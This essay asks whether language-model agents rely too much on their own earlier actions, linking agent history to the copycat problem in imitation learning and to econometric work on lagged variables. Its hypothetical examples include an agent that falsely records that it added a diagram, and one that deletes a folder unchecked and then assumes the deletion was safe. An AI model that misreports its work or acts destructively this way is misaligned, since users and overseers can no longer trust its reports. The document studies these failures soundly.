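# Do Language-Model Agents Rely Too Much on Their Own Earlier Actions?

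## How an agent's own outputs become its inputs

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a message, and the environment returns a result. Both are added to the text the model reads before it writes its next action. After fifty steps, much of that text may be the model's own earlier writing. In a similar setup, engineers who train cars and robots by imitation have found that a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) sometimes learns to repeat its last action when it should respond to what it currently observes. Language-model agents might likewise rely too much on what they have already done and said.

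### A run of a few steps

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the example of a user who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a README, the text file that introduces a software project. On the first call, the model receives a system message, a list of the tools it may use, standing instructions, a description of its file permissions, the name of the working folder and, last, the user's request. The model wrote none of this input. It then writes a short piece of reasoning about the diagram and a call to its shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

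The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness does. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its actions and returns the results. On the second call, the model reads everything from the first call again, plus the reasoning and command it wrote and the contents of the README that the command printed. Bolin's example skips over the calls that follow, but the harness adds their commands and results in the same way. The turn ends when the model, instead of making another tool call, tells the user that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the next call includes this complaint along with the model's earlier reasoning, commands and message, and the results of the commands.

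Everything that comes from earlier steps, the model's own actions and statements as well as the results, is the agent's history. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as one line:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is everything the model reads at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it writes, $o_t$ is the result, and $\oplus$ means "append". Almost every harness appends the action word for word, whether or not it worked, followed by whatever the computer printed. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which also let the model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought affects only what the model reads next, since it doesn't change the environment or return a result.

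The history cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the input for later turns. An agent working from such a summary reads its own account of the results instead of the results themselves.

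The world state is what the agent's actions actually changed, such as files, database rows and sent messages, regardless of what its history records. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, the agent can read or change the database only through tool calls, so its picture of the world consists of earlier results and its own remarks about them, either of which can be out of date. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds on *τ-bench*, scores agents on the final world state, so many different sequences of actions can count as correct.

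### Prediction and imitation

A language model produces text one token at a time. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that follow a prompt $x$, it is:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \, P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

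A language model assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Next-token training adjusts the model to make these probabilities as high as possible on recorded text, which someone else wrote. During generation, the model instead continues from tokens it produced itself, so any mistake it makes becomes part of the input for predicting later tokens. The training objective does not directly account for this feedback.

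*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a language model into an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to continue all kinds of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues, reinforcing the replies they prefer. The model still produces each reply by completing the assistant's part of a dialogue, and it produces an agent's next command the same way.

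This resembles how engineers teach robots from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is a special case, in which the situation is the text so far and the expert's action is the next token. The resemblance is closest for pre-training. Once developers reward a model for results, it is no longer only copying what an expert wrote, and a habit picked up from imitation might weaken or disappear, though experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

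Behavioural cloning can produce a policy that treats an effect of the expert's actions as their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a policy that learns to drive from images showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well in the recordings that the policy can score well by braking when the light is on and ignoring pedestrians. Testing on more recordings from the same expert will not expose the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there as well. When the policy itself drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a policy that relies on the light will not brake when it should.

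Causal confusion means learning to act on a variable that predicts the expert's action without causing it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) distinguishes a visible distraction, like the brake light, from an influence that the expert could see but the imitator cannot. When the misleading variable is the expert's own previous action, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. An expert's actions usually change slowly, so repeating the previous action is right nearly all the time on recorded data.

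An agent's history contains its previous actions, so its earlier outputs can change what it does next. For language models, the usual term for this effect is self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the case in which past errors make new errors more likely. The broader sense is neutral and includes useful behavior, such as when an agent writes "next, run the tests" and then runs them.

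### When an agent should use its past

Much of what an agent needs to know, such as its plan, appears only in its own earlier output. The thoughts that Yao and colleagues added break a goal into parts, note which part is finished and adjust the plan when something goes wrong, and they are useful only if later steps follow them. Similarly, an agent that has renamed a function in fifteen of thirty files should use the same new name in the rest, even if another name would have worked just as well at the start.

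The history also records what the agent has tried. A result such as "no matches found" means little without the search that produced it, and an agent that could not see its earlier searches would have no reason to try a different one.

The history can also hold facts that the agent can no longer observe. In an example from Wen and colleagues about driving, a single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, but earlier frames can supply that information. Similarly, when an agent looked up a customer's order twenty steps ago, the order is now visible only in the history. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends that agents keep notes outside the history, such as a to-do list or a progress file, and read them back later. In its example, Claude plays a Pokémon game and tallies how many steps it has spent training in one place and how many levels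 it has gained. After the harness clears the history, the agent uses those notes to work out what it was doing.

An agent can depend on its earlier output without over-relying on it. It over-relies when, with the task and the world state held fixed, a change in the recorded earlier output changes its next action in a way that lowers performance. Suppose the task is to add a diagram to a README that doesn't have one yet. In one version of the history, the agent has wrongly written that it added the diagram. In another, that sentence is missing and everything else is the same, including the file on disk. If the agent stops work in the first case but opens the file and draws the diagram in the second, the false sentence caused the agent to fail the task.

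In this definition, "changes its next action" has to mean a change in how often the agent takes each action, because a model samples its output and two runs can differ by chance. If the altered sentence only moves the diagram from the top of the file to the bottom, that is self-conditioning, but it does no harm. Deleting the only record of a customer's order number would also make an agent do worse, but because it lacked information. A false note that the agent had no way to check would mislead anyone. The most informative cases are those in which the agent could still find the right action from the rest of the history or a quick look at the file, but its earlier words lead it to a different one.

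### Four explanations to tell apart

If an agent behaves worse after certain outputs of its own, there are at least four possible causes. Several may apply at once, and they require different fixes.

An agent may mistakenly treat its own past action as evidence of a fact that an expert would have known before acting. This mistake is called an auto-suggestive delusion. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so an observer can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. A model trained on records of the expert picks a box without that knowledge. If it then treats its own pick as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize is inside. A coding agent could make the same mistake if it deleted a folder without checking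 and then assumed it had been safe to delete, because the people in its training data mostly checked first.

A cruder possibility is that the model copies the text, since words already in its context become more likely to appear again, whatever they mean. Gumaan observes that recording a failed command both puts the exact string where the model can copy it and gives the model evidence that the string did not work. One can separate these effects by keeping the command and replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that doesn't indicate success or failure. If the model is then more likely to repeat the command than it would be with a history in which the command never appeared, the increase comes from the string's presence. If copying is the problem, a clearer error message will not fix it, but removing the string from the history might. Under the first explanation, the fact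 that an action took place matters more than its wording, so a paraphrase of the action should mislead the model nearly as much as the original.

A model may also treat its own words differently from other people's. Each item in an agent's history has a role label, and in Codex these labels also set priority, with system messages first, then the developer's, the user's and finally the assistant's own. Training could make a model rely too much on text under its own label, or it could just give the model too little practice at disputing that text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues for the second explanation, since post-training gives a model much practice at responding to users and tools but very little at finding and rejecting claims in its own reasoning. A natural way to test whether the label matters is to keep the words the same and present a claim from the model's reasoning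 as if it came from a user or a tool.

A text's label does not always show who wrote it, though. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that saves an unchecked note about a customer. Four days later, the agent looks the customer up in a new session, and the note comes back as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp. The model's guess now looks like a fact from the database. An agent that accepts it may be trusting tools too much rather than favoring its own words.

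Finally, the earlier action may have changed the agent's environment. An agent that overwrites a settings file at step 4 and fails at step 9 may have read its history correctly and failed because the file is broken. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluation, agents modify their environment as they work, which lets mistakes propagate and compound. This is a real effect of earlier actions, but it is not over-reliance on them, and editing the history will not repair the file. In an ordinary run, the record of the bad action and the damage to the file are always present together, so the log alone cannot show which caused the later failure. Researchers can separate them by editing the history and leaving the files unchanged, or by starting an agent with an empty history on the damaged files.

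Models recall less accurately from a long text than from a short one, whoever wrote it. Anthropic's guide to context engineering calls this "context rot" and gives two reasons for it. A text of $n$ tokens has on the order of $n^2$ pairs of tokens for the model to relate, and long sequences are rarer than short ones in training. An agent that gets worse by step 80 may therefore be doing so because its history is long. Sinha and colleagues treat this as a rival hypothesis to self-conditioning. A fair test of the two has to compare histories of the same length that differ only in the content of the agent's earlier outputs.

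## The copycat problem in driving and robot imitation

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have reported that driving policies trained by imitation sometimes drive worse when given several recent camera frames instead of only the latest one. This happens even though the extra frames contain more information and the policies predict the expert's recorded actions better with them.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce a clear case from a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies with the same architecture to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one policy received the car's recent path. That policy was better at predicting recordings held back from training, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 for the other (lower is better). But when the two policies drove, the one with the history scored 145 for distance, against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4, although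 collisions varied a great deal between drives. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because an overfitted policy would predict the held-back recordings worse.

### A car that waits at a green light

Wen and colleagues explained the pattern in 2020 with a car at a traffic light. The expert brakes while the light is red and presses the throttle once it turns green. If 0 stands for braking and 1 for throttle, the recording looks like this:

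$$0, 0, 0, \dots, 0, 1, 1, \dots, 1$$

A copycat policy always repeats the previous action. In a prediction test on a 200-step recording, that action is always the expert's, so the policy makes only one mistake, when the light changes, and is correct again at the next step. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own. It starts with the brake on, so it is still braking long after the light has turned green, a failure that the prediction test does not reveal.

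The policy can infer its previous action without being given it as an input. Two successive frames show whether the car moved, and from that the policy can infer whether the driver was braking. Wen and colleagues proposed that the copycat problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes. Driving actions are strongly correlated over time. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 100 hours of simulated driving, the squared change in action from one step to the next was below 0.001 in 69% of steps and at least 0.1 in only 9%.

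Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called the driving version the "inertia problem", in which the car stops and never moves again. In their tests, this ended a larger share of drives when the policy had more training data. That makes sense if the policy is copying its last action, because more driving data contains the same proportion of waiting, so copying remains just as accurate. The problem can also occur when the policy doesn't see past frames. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it in a policy that reads the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

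### What the remedies reveal about the cause

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem by adding the previous action to the policy's observations in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Comparison policies received the ordinary screen, or random noise in place of the action. Every policy predicted expert actions held out from training almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the expert's score, while those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the number on its screen predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policy did, but played worse.

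Their remedy was to train one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then ran it in the environment with different subsets and used the total score from each run to work out which inputs to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search settled within tens of runs on a subset that left out the previous action, and this recovered most of the lost performance. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to act well, but not enough for the policy to learn which input to ignore. This is good evidence that the wrong choice of input can cause the failure, but weaker evidence about ordinary driving, because the researchers added the misleading input themselves and their method relies on separating the inputs cleanly.

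In their 2020 experiments, Wen and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots without adding any artificial cues to the observations. The policies observed joint positions but not speeds, so they needed two successive observations to tell how the robot was moving. To check for copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

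The remedy sets two networks against each other. An encoder turns the observations into features $e_t$, from which the policy chooses its action. An adversary tries to recover the previous action from those features, and training pushes the encoder to make the adversary fail. Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far, though, since the right next action is usually similar to it. The adversary therefore also receives the expert's true next action, $a_t$, and the encoder maximizes the uncertainty that remains:

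$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

The encoder removes only the information about the previous action that $a_t$ does not already provide, because removing the rest would not improve its training objective. The full method also includes an information bottleneck, which penalizes the total amount of information in the features. Average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on the two-legged Walker2D.

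On Hopper, the policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had about ten times the plain imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward. Much of the plain imitator's accuracy must have come from information that did not help it act. The previous action may not be the only source of the problem, because the bottleneck alone, which does not single out that action, raised Hopper's reward to 473 and matched the full method on HalfCheetah. In five of the six tasks, plain imitators did better with two observations than with one. The policies in these experiments used their history badly but still mostly gained from having it. The stronger claim that history makes a policy worse rests on the driving studies.

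Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, left the policy's inputs alone and changed how much each recorded step counts in training. They reasoned that copying fails only at "changepoints", such as the moment the light turns green. Suppose these make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recording and the copycat has an error of 1 at each and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is then $\epsilon$. The policy that would drive best also has some error on the recording, $E^*$, because demonstrations are noisy and images are hard to interpret. Training will prefer the copycat over that policy whenever:

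$$E^* > \epsilon$$

They acknowledge that the argument is a simplification, but it suggests a remedy. They trained a copycat model that took only past actions as input, found the steps where it was most wrong, and gave those steps more weight when training the real policy. They tested this in dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the percentage of test drives each policy completed, first with the car's speed as an input and then without it.

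| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Latest frame and six earlier ones | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Same frames, changepoints weighted more | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the policy could read its speed, the earlier frames added little useful information, and the plain policy drove worse with them. When it could not, the frames helped more than copying hurt. Whether history hurts therefore depends on how much the policy needs it. In both settings, the reweighted policy had the same frames as the plain one and could have recovered its previous action just as easily, yet it drove better. The failure therefore requires a training objective that rewards copying past actions, as well as the ability to see them. Reweighting only partly fixed the problem. The reweighted policy's actions were still easier to predict than the expert's, and some policies failed to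 stay in their lane when changepoints were weighted too heavily.

Chuang and colleagues instead split the policy in two. The first part takes the history as input and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. Repeating the last action means predicting zero change, so this part has to learn what makes the expert change actions. The second part takes the current frame and the first part's features, and outputs the action. In dense CARLA traffic with speed withheld, this policy completed 52 drives on average, compared with 34 for the plain policy with history and 42 for the keyframe method.

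In one control experiment, they trained the history part to predict the previous action itself. This should have encouraged copying, but the policy still completed 47 drives. Results varied by about five drives between training runs, so the gap between 47 and 52 is uncertain. Still, most of the improvement over 34 seems to come from giving the current frame its own path to the decision, whatever the history part has learned.

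Their most direct evidence comes from editing the history. They picked moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving, then replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. The plain policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases, though nothing in the scene required it, compared with 23% for the keyframe method and 16% for their own. Since the current frame stayed the same, the edited history must have caused the switch. The policy may partly be reacting to unusual input, because a moving car rarely produces seven identical frames. But a car standing still on a clear road should set off, so a policy that stops is making the inertia mistake.

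### Newer policies with longer histories

The policies described so far mostly use regression, which gives a single best guess at the next action. Many newer robot policies use diffusion: they start from random numbers and refine them, step by step, into a short sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, asked whether diffusion policies also copy. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before and compared its error on the expert's runs with its error on the policy's own:

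$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\text{error on the expert's actions}}{\text{error on the policy's actions}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from one another more predictably than the expert's, as a copycat's would. On three simulated tasks, regression policies scored above 1 and diffusion policies scored far below it. Torne and colleagues read the low scores as a sign that diffusion policies use past actions too little. The ratio alone can't establish this, because a jerky policy would also score low, however much it relied on its past actions. Stronger evidence comes from the remedy, past-token prediction, in which the policy has to output its past actions along with its future ones. This encourages it to keep the kind of information that the 2020 adversary removed. On four real-robot tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies trained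 this way succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without history succeeded 15% of the time, and those with history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues re-examined this result across almost 200 policies in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026). All their ordinary long-history policies already predicted past actions, but some still did poorly. Part of the earlier success came from freezing the network that processes images, which Torne and colleagues had described as a way to save computation. The type of network also mattered, and with a better one and a typical number of demonstrations, policies with histories of up to 80 steps did well on many tasks.

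With half as many demonstrations, longer histories lowered success on several tasks. On one of them, Agarwal and colleagues found, as in the Grand Theft Auto study, that policies with longer histories predicted held-back demonstrations better but performed worse. They suspect that the policies overfitted and then performed poorly in situations caused by their own errors. A policy could show this pattern without copying its previous action, and they note that nobody has yet tested rigorously whether causal confusion explains failures in diffusion policies. Their result also comes from a single training run.

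A robot may also repeat itself because it remembers too little. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of having a robot carry out several predicted actions before it takes a new observation. They scripted two experts for a furniture-assembly task. The first chose its actions using only the current and previous states. The second also followed a hidden plan, paused at some stages for a number of steps unknown to the imitator, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. Policies given only two frames imitated the first expert best when they took a new observation after every action. They imitated the second expert, or a human, better when they carried out several actions between observations.

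The failures occurred because two frames don't show how long the expert has been pausing or how many times it has lined up a table leg. When these policies took a new observation after every action, some kept lining up the leg and never picked it up. More history helped, even though an observer might call that repetition copying. In a real-world task of tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy that took a new observation after every two actions succeeded in 50% of trials with two frames, 90% with eight and 75% with twelve. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the drop at twelve could be chance, though Zeng and colleagues saw similar declines elsewhere once extra history had stopped being useful.

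They conclude that more data, more computing power and better architectures have weakened the old case against giving policies a long history. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, however, calls the whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Each form has needed its own fix, except when researchers use DAgger, a labor-intensive method that asks the expert what to do in situations the imitator gets itself into. The paper also notes that the cause is disputed, and that at least one earlier work attributes the failures to covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own actions take it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The copycat and covariate-shift explanations overlap, because the copycat's shortcut causes failures only after such a shift. It would be premature to assume that scale alone removes the problem,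 because the encouraging results come mainly from robot arms that learned one task at a time, and more data made the inertia problem in driving worse.

### When a language-model agent would have the same problem

The condition that past actions be recoverable is easily met for a language-model agent, because its history lists them word for word. A driving policy has to infer them from images.

Strong correlation between actions is less certain. An agent's commands usually differ from one step to the next, so repeating the last one exactly would rarely predict an expert's next command. But some stretches of work are more repetitive. Suppose a programmer looking for an error pages through a log with the same command forty times, then finds the error and opens the faulty file. An imitator that always asks for the next page would be wrong only once, at the important step of opening the file.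 A copycat can also follow a more complicated rule that uses only past actions, such as always running the tests after an edit, whatever the edit's result showed.

Copying must also fit the training data better than the alternatives the model can learn. The 2021 argument implies that this is most likely when experts rarely change course and the reasons for their changes are hard to read from the results. Examples in which a clear error message is followed by a new approach discourage copying, because a model that uses the message will predict the next command better than one that ignores it. Any habit of copying would then have to survive later training that rewards the agent for finishing tasks.

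Copying is a problem only if the past action is also a poor guide to what the agent should do now. De Haan and colleagues assume that the past action did not influence the expert's choice, but people who write software do follow their earlier plans, much as Zeng and colleagues' second expert did. An agent that learned to ignore its past would imitate them badly. Repetition in an agent's log is therefore weak evidence of the copycat problem. The agent may also repeat itself because it has too little history, like the robot that kept lining up the table leg. A better test is to edit the agent's history, as Chuang and colleagues did with driving policies, and see whether its next choice gets worse.

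## What econometrics says about using the last action as a predictor

Economists and political scientists often predict an outcome partly from its own previous value, called a lagged dependent variable or lag, as when they predict this year's wage from last year's. An imitator that predicts an expert's next action from the last one is fitting the same kind of regression, and a simple version of it shows how a policy can predict the expert's actions better but act worse. The same methods can be used on logs of agent runs to help tell whether one error caused the next or the task was just hard.

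### How much weight the last action gets

Suppose an expert's action at step $t$ is a number, such as how hard a driver brakes:

$$y_t = b\,x_t + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a signal that the imitator can also see, such as the distance to the next car, and $b$ is how strongly the expert responds to it. The hidden factor $u_t$ is everything else that affects the action and that the imitator cannot see, such as the driver's tiredness or a cyclist outside the camera's view. The signal and the hidden factor are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both change gradually, and the correlation between one step and the next is $f$ for the signal and $r$ for the hidden factor. The expert ignores the previous action, so the correct weight on that action is zero.

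The imitator has to learn its weights from recordings. It predicts the action as

$$\hat{y}_t = c\,x_t + a\,y_{t-1}$$

and least squares, the standard method, picks the $a$ and $c$ that give the smallest average squared error. To find $a$, first subtract from the previous action whatever the current signal already predicts about it, which is $bf x_t$. The remainder has a variance of $b^2(1-f^2)+1$, where the first term comes from the old signal and the 1 comes from the old hidden factor. Its covariance with the current action is $r$, because the hidden factor is all they have in common. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the first weight, and the second follows from it:

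$$a = \frac{r}{b^2(1-f^2)+1}, \qquad c = b(1-af)$$

The last action gets weight because it partly reflects the hidden factor, much of which persists to the next step. It also partly reflects the signal, so the signal's weight falls to compensate. With $b=1$ and $f=r=0.9$, the last action gets a weight of 0.76 when it should get 0, and the signal gets 0.32 when it should get 1. Least squares reaches these weights even with unlimited data, so more demonstrations would not correct them.

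These weights fit the recordings better than the correct ones do. A policy that uses only the signal, with the correct weight of 1, has a mean squared error of 1.00 because it ignores the hidden factor. Adding the last action cuts the error to 0.32. Any training method that minimizes prediction error will therefore select the policy with the wrong weights.

When the policy acts, $y_{t-1}$ is its own previous output, which carries no information about the hidden factor. Suppose the policy outputs its best guess, with no random sampling, and the signal rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. The policy should respond with 1 immediately. Instead it responds with 0.32, then 0.56, 0.74, 0.88 and 0.99, passes 1 at the sixth step, and settles at $c/(1-a)$, or 1.31. It overshoots because least squares fitted the weights to signals that tend to fade, and this signal stays at 1. If the signal drops back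 to 0 once the policy has settled, the next output is still 0.99. The policy responds late to both changes, like the car that waits at a green light.

When the signal varies as it did in the recordings, the mean squared gap between the policy's action and $x_t$ is 0.25, compared with 0 for the policy that uses only the signal. The hidden factor could be something that matters, like the cyclist, in which case the right target is $x_t + u_t$. Neither policy has access to $u_t$, so both errors rise by 1, to 1.25 and 1.00. On the recordings the errors were 0.32 and 1.00, so the ranking of the two policies reverses, as it did in the Grand Theft Auto study.

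The table shows how the result depends on the two kinds of persistence, with $b=1$ throughout. The last column is the mean squared gap from $x_t$ when the policy acts.

| Signal's persistence ($f$) | Hidden factor's persistence ($r$) | Weight on last action | Weight on signal | Error on recordings | Error when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
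| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the signal is still correlated over time, and so are the expert's actions, but the last action gets no weight. Slowly changing actions are therefore not enough to produce this bias. Something the imitator cannot read from the scene must also persist. In the last row, the policy gives the signal exactly the right weight but still acts badly, because it adds 45% of its previous output to each new one.

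This account doesn't explain every copycat policy. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) notes that the examples de Haan and colleagues used contain no hidden factor, since the learner sees everything that influenced the expert. The paper attributes the failures in those examples to covariate shift. Without a hidden factor, least squares with enough data and a flexible enough model would give the last action no weight. But a real policy has limited data, and a cue that is visible but hard to extract from an image may act like a hidden one until the policy learns to extract it.

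### Should researchers leave the lag out?

Political scientists have argued about this regression for more than two decades. Researchers were adding last year's value of the outcome to a regression and finding that the causes they cared about no longer seemed to matter. Christopher Achen's 2000 conference paper, *Why Lagged Dependent Variables Can Suppress the Explanatory Power of Other Independent Variables*, gave the explanation derived above: if unmeasured causes persist, the regression attributes to the lag effects that belong to the other variables. The paper was influential but remained unpublished.

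Several replies defended the lag. In *Dynamic Models for Dynamic Theories* (2006), Keele and Kelly simulated data for which they knew the right answer and compared the lag with other ways of handling time. They found that the lag is the wrong choice in some circumstances but remains suitable when the theory holds that the past affects the present.

Beck and Katz (2011) wrote in *Modeling Dynamics in Time-Series–Cross-Section Political Economy Data* that there is "nothing pernicious" in using a lagged outcome as a predictor. They argue that a cause with a small weight can still have a large effect. If a cause has weight $\beta$ and the lag has weight $\phi$, a lasting one-unit change in the cause has an immediate effect of $\beta$ and an eventual effect of $\beta/(1-\phi)$, which is ten times larger when $\phi = 0.9$. They add that if including the lag makes a supposed cause look weaker, the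 cause may really be weak. In their view, the problem arises when a model with a lag also has errors that are correlated over time and is estimated by ordinary least squares. Other estimation methods handle that combination, and researchers can test whether the residuals are still correlated.

The worked example supports part of this defence. Anyone who took the signal's weight of 0.32 as its whole effect would greatly underestimate it. But the estimated eventual effect, 1.31, is too high, because the true effect is 1 at every horizon.

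The example also shows a limit to the reassurance that Beck and Katz take from Achen's mathematics. There, the bias is proportional to the correlation of the errors, so a small correlation does little harm. The formula for $a$ is consistent with this, because $a$ is proportional to $r$. But the analyst cannot see $r$, only the errors left over after fitting the regression. In the worked example, those leftover errors have a correlation of just 0.14 from one step to the next, while the hidden factor's correlation is 0.9. A test on 300 observations would usually detect a correlation of 0.14, but an analyst who dismissed it as small would accept a regression that understates the signal's weight by two thirds.

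Wilkins (2017), in *To Lag or Not to Lag?*, recommended adding more lags, both of the outcome and of its causes. In simulations built on the same process that critics had used against the lag, this gave much more accurate estimates. Cook and Webb (2021), in *Lagged Outcomes, Lagged Predictors, and Lagged Errors*, set out the algebra behind the idea, which goes back to the 1960s. The hidden factor equals $r$ times its previous value plus a fresh random part $e_t$. Its previous value is whatever part of the last action the last signal did not explain, or $y_{t-1} - b\,x_{t-1}$. Substituting this into the expert's rule gives

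$$y_t = r\,y_{t-1} + b\,x_t - r b\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

An imitator that is also given the previous signal can therefore recover the correct weight on the current signal. In the worked example, the current signal's weight returns to 1, the last action's weight is 0.9, the previous signal's weight is −0.9, and the error on the recordings falls to 0.19.

Cook and Webb caution against attributing these weights entirely to persistence in the hidden factor without checking, because an older signal may have its own effect. For example, presidential approval may respond to last month's consumer confidence as well as this month's. If all the persistence is in the hidden factor, the weight on the previous signal must equal minus the product of the other two weights, as it does here (−0.9 = −(0.9 × 1)). Researchers can test whether their estimates fit this restriction.

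Cook and Webb derived a similar test for the longer regression that Wilkins proposed and tried the test on simulated data. When a cause's delayed effect was one twentieth of its immediate effect, the test detected the difference 89% of the time with 1,000 time points but only 14% with 50. A single 50-step agent run would be a short series by this standard.

For imitation, the dispute implies that a policy can safely give its last action a large weight if it also sees what that action was responding to. Suppose the corrected policy takes its own earlier actions as input and starts out correct. Its last action minus its last signal is zero, which indicates no hidden factor, so it keeps responding correctly. A language-model agent's history usually includes the results that each earlier action responded to, so the agent is better placed than a policy that sees only the last action and the current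 scene.

This safety disappears once something pushes the policy's action off course. If one output is too high by 1, the corrected policy responds as if a hidden factor had caused the excess, repeating 0.9 of it at the next step, 0.81 at the step after, and still 0.35 after ten steps. A language model produces such deviations itself, because it samples its outputs. If the policy here sampled its actions with the same spread as the expert's, its deviations would build up until they had a variance of 1, the same as the hidden factor's. In this numerical version of the auto-suggestive delusion, the policy would vary as much as the expert does, but its variations would correspond to nothing in the world.

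### Errors that follow errors

The lag also causes trouble for people who study agents from the outside. If an analyst finds in the logs of many runs that an agent is more likely to make an error right after making one, that pattern alone doesn't show that the first error helped cause the second.

Imagine instead that half the tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of an error at every step, and half are hard, with a 35% chance. Within a task, each step is independent of the last, so no error causes another. An error is nonetheless a clue about which kind of task the agent is working on. After an error, the chance that the task is hard is 87.5%, and the chance of an error at the next step is

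$$\frac{0.05^2 + 0.35^2}{0.05 + 0.35} = 0.31$$

After a success, the task is hard only 41% of the time, and the chance of an error at the next step is 17%. After two errors in a row, the chance of another error is 34%. Judging by the logs, the agent's errors would seem to cause further errors.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave the standard names to the two reasons an earlier outcome can predict a later one. State dependence means that the earlier outcome truly affects the later one, so an otherwise identical person who had not had the experience would behave differently. Unobserved heterogeneity means that people differ in lasting ways the analyst has not measured. If these differences are the only reason the past predicts the future, the apparent state dependence is spurious.

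He illustrated the difference with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns contain different mixtures and each person puts the ball back, someone who has drawn red before is more likely to draw it again because that person's urn probably holds more red balls. The easy and hard tasks are like these urns. If everyone starts with the same mixture but each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, the draws themselves change the odds, which is real state dependence.

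The distinction mattered for unemployment policy, which economists disagreed about. A short-term jobs program has lasting benefits if being out of work makes a person less employable, but not if some people are just more prone to unemployment. The designer of a harness faces a similar choice. Deleting an agent's errors from its history could help if those errors cause new ones, but it would not help if the agent keeps making errors because the task is hard.

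In data on married women's employment, Heckman found that earlier work did affect later work for women past their childbearing years. However, estimates that accounted poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated this effect.

Even true state dependence would not prove that an agent relies too much on its history, because an earlier error may affect later actions by damaging the files the agent is working on.

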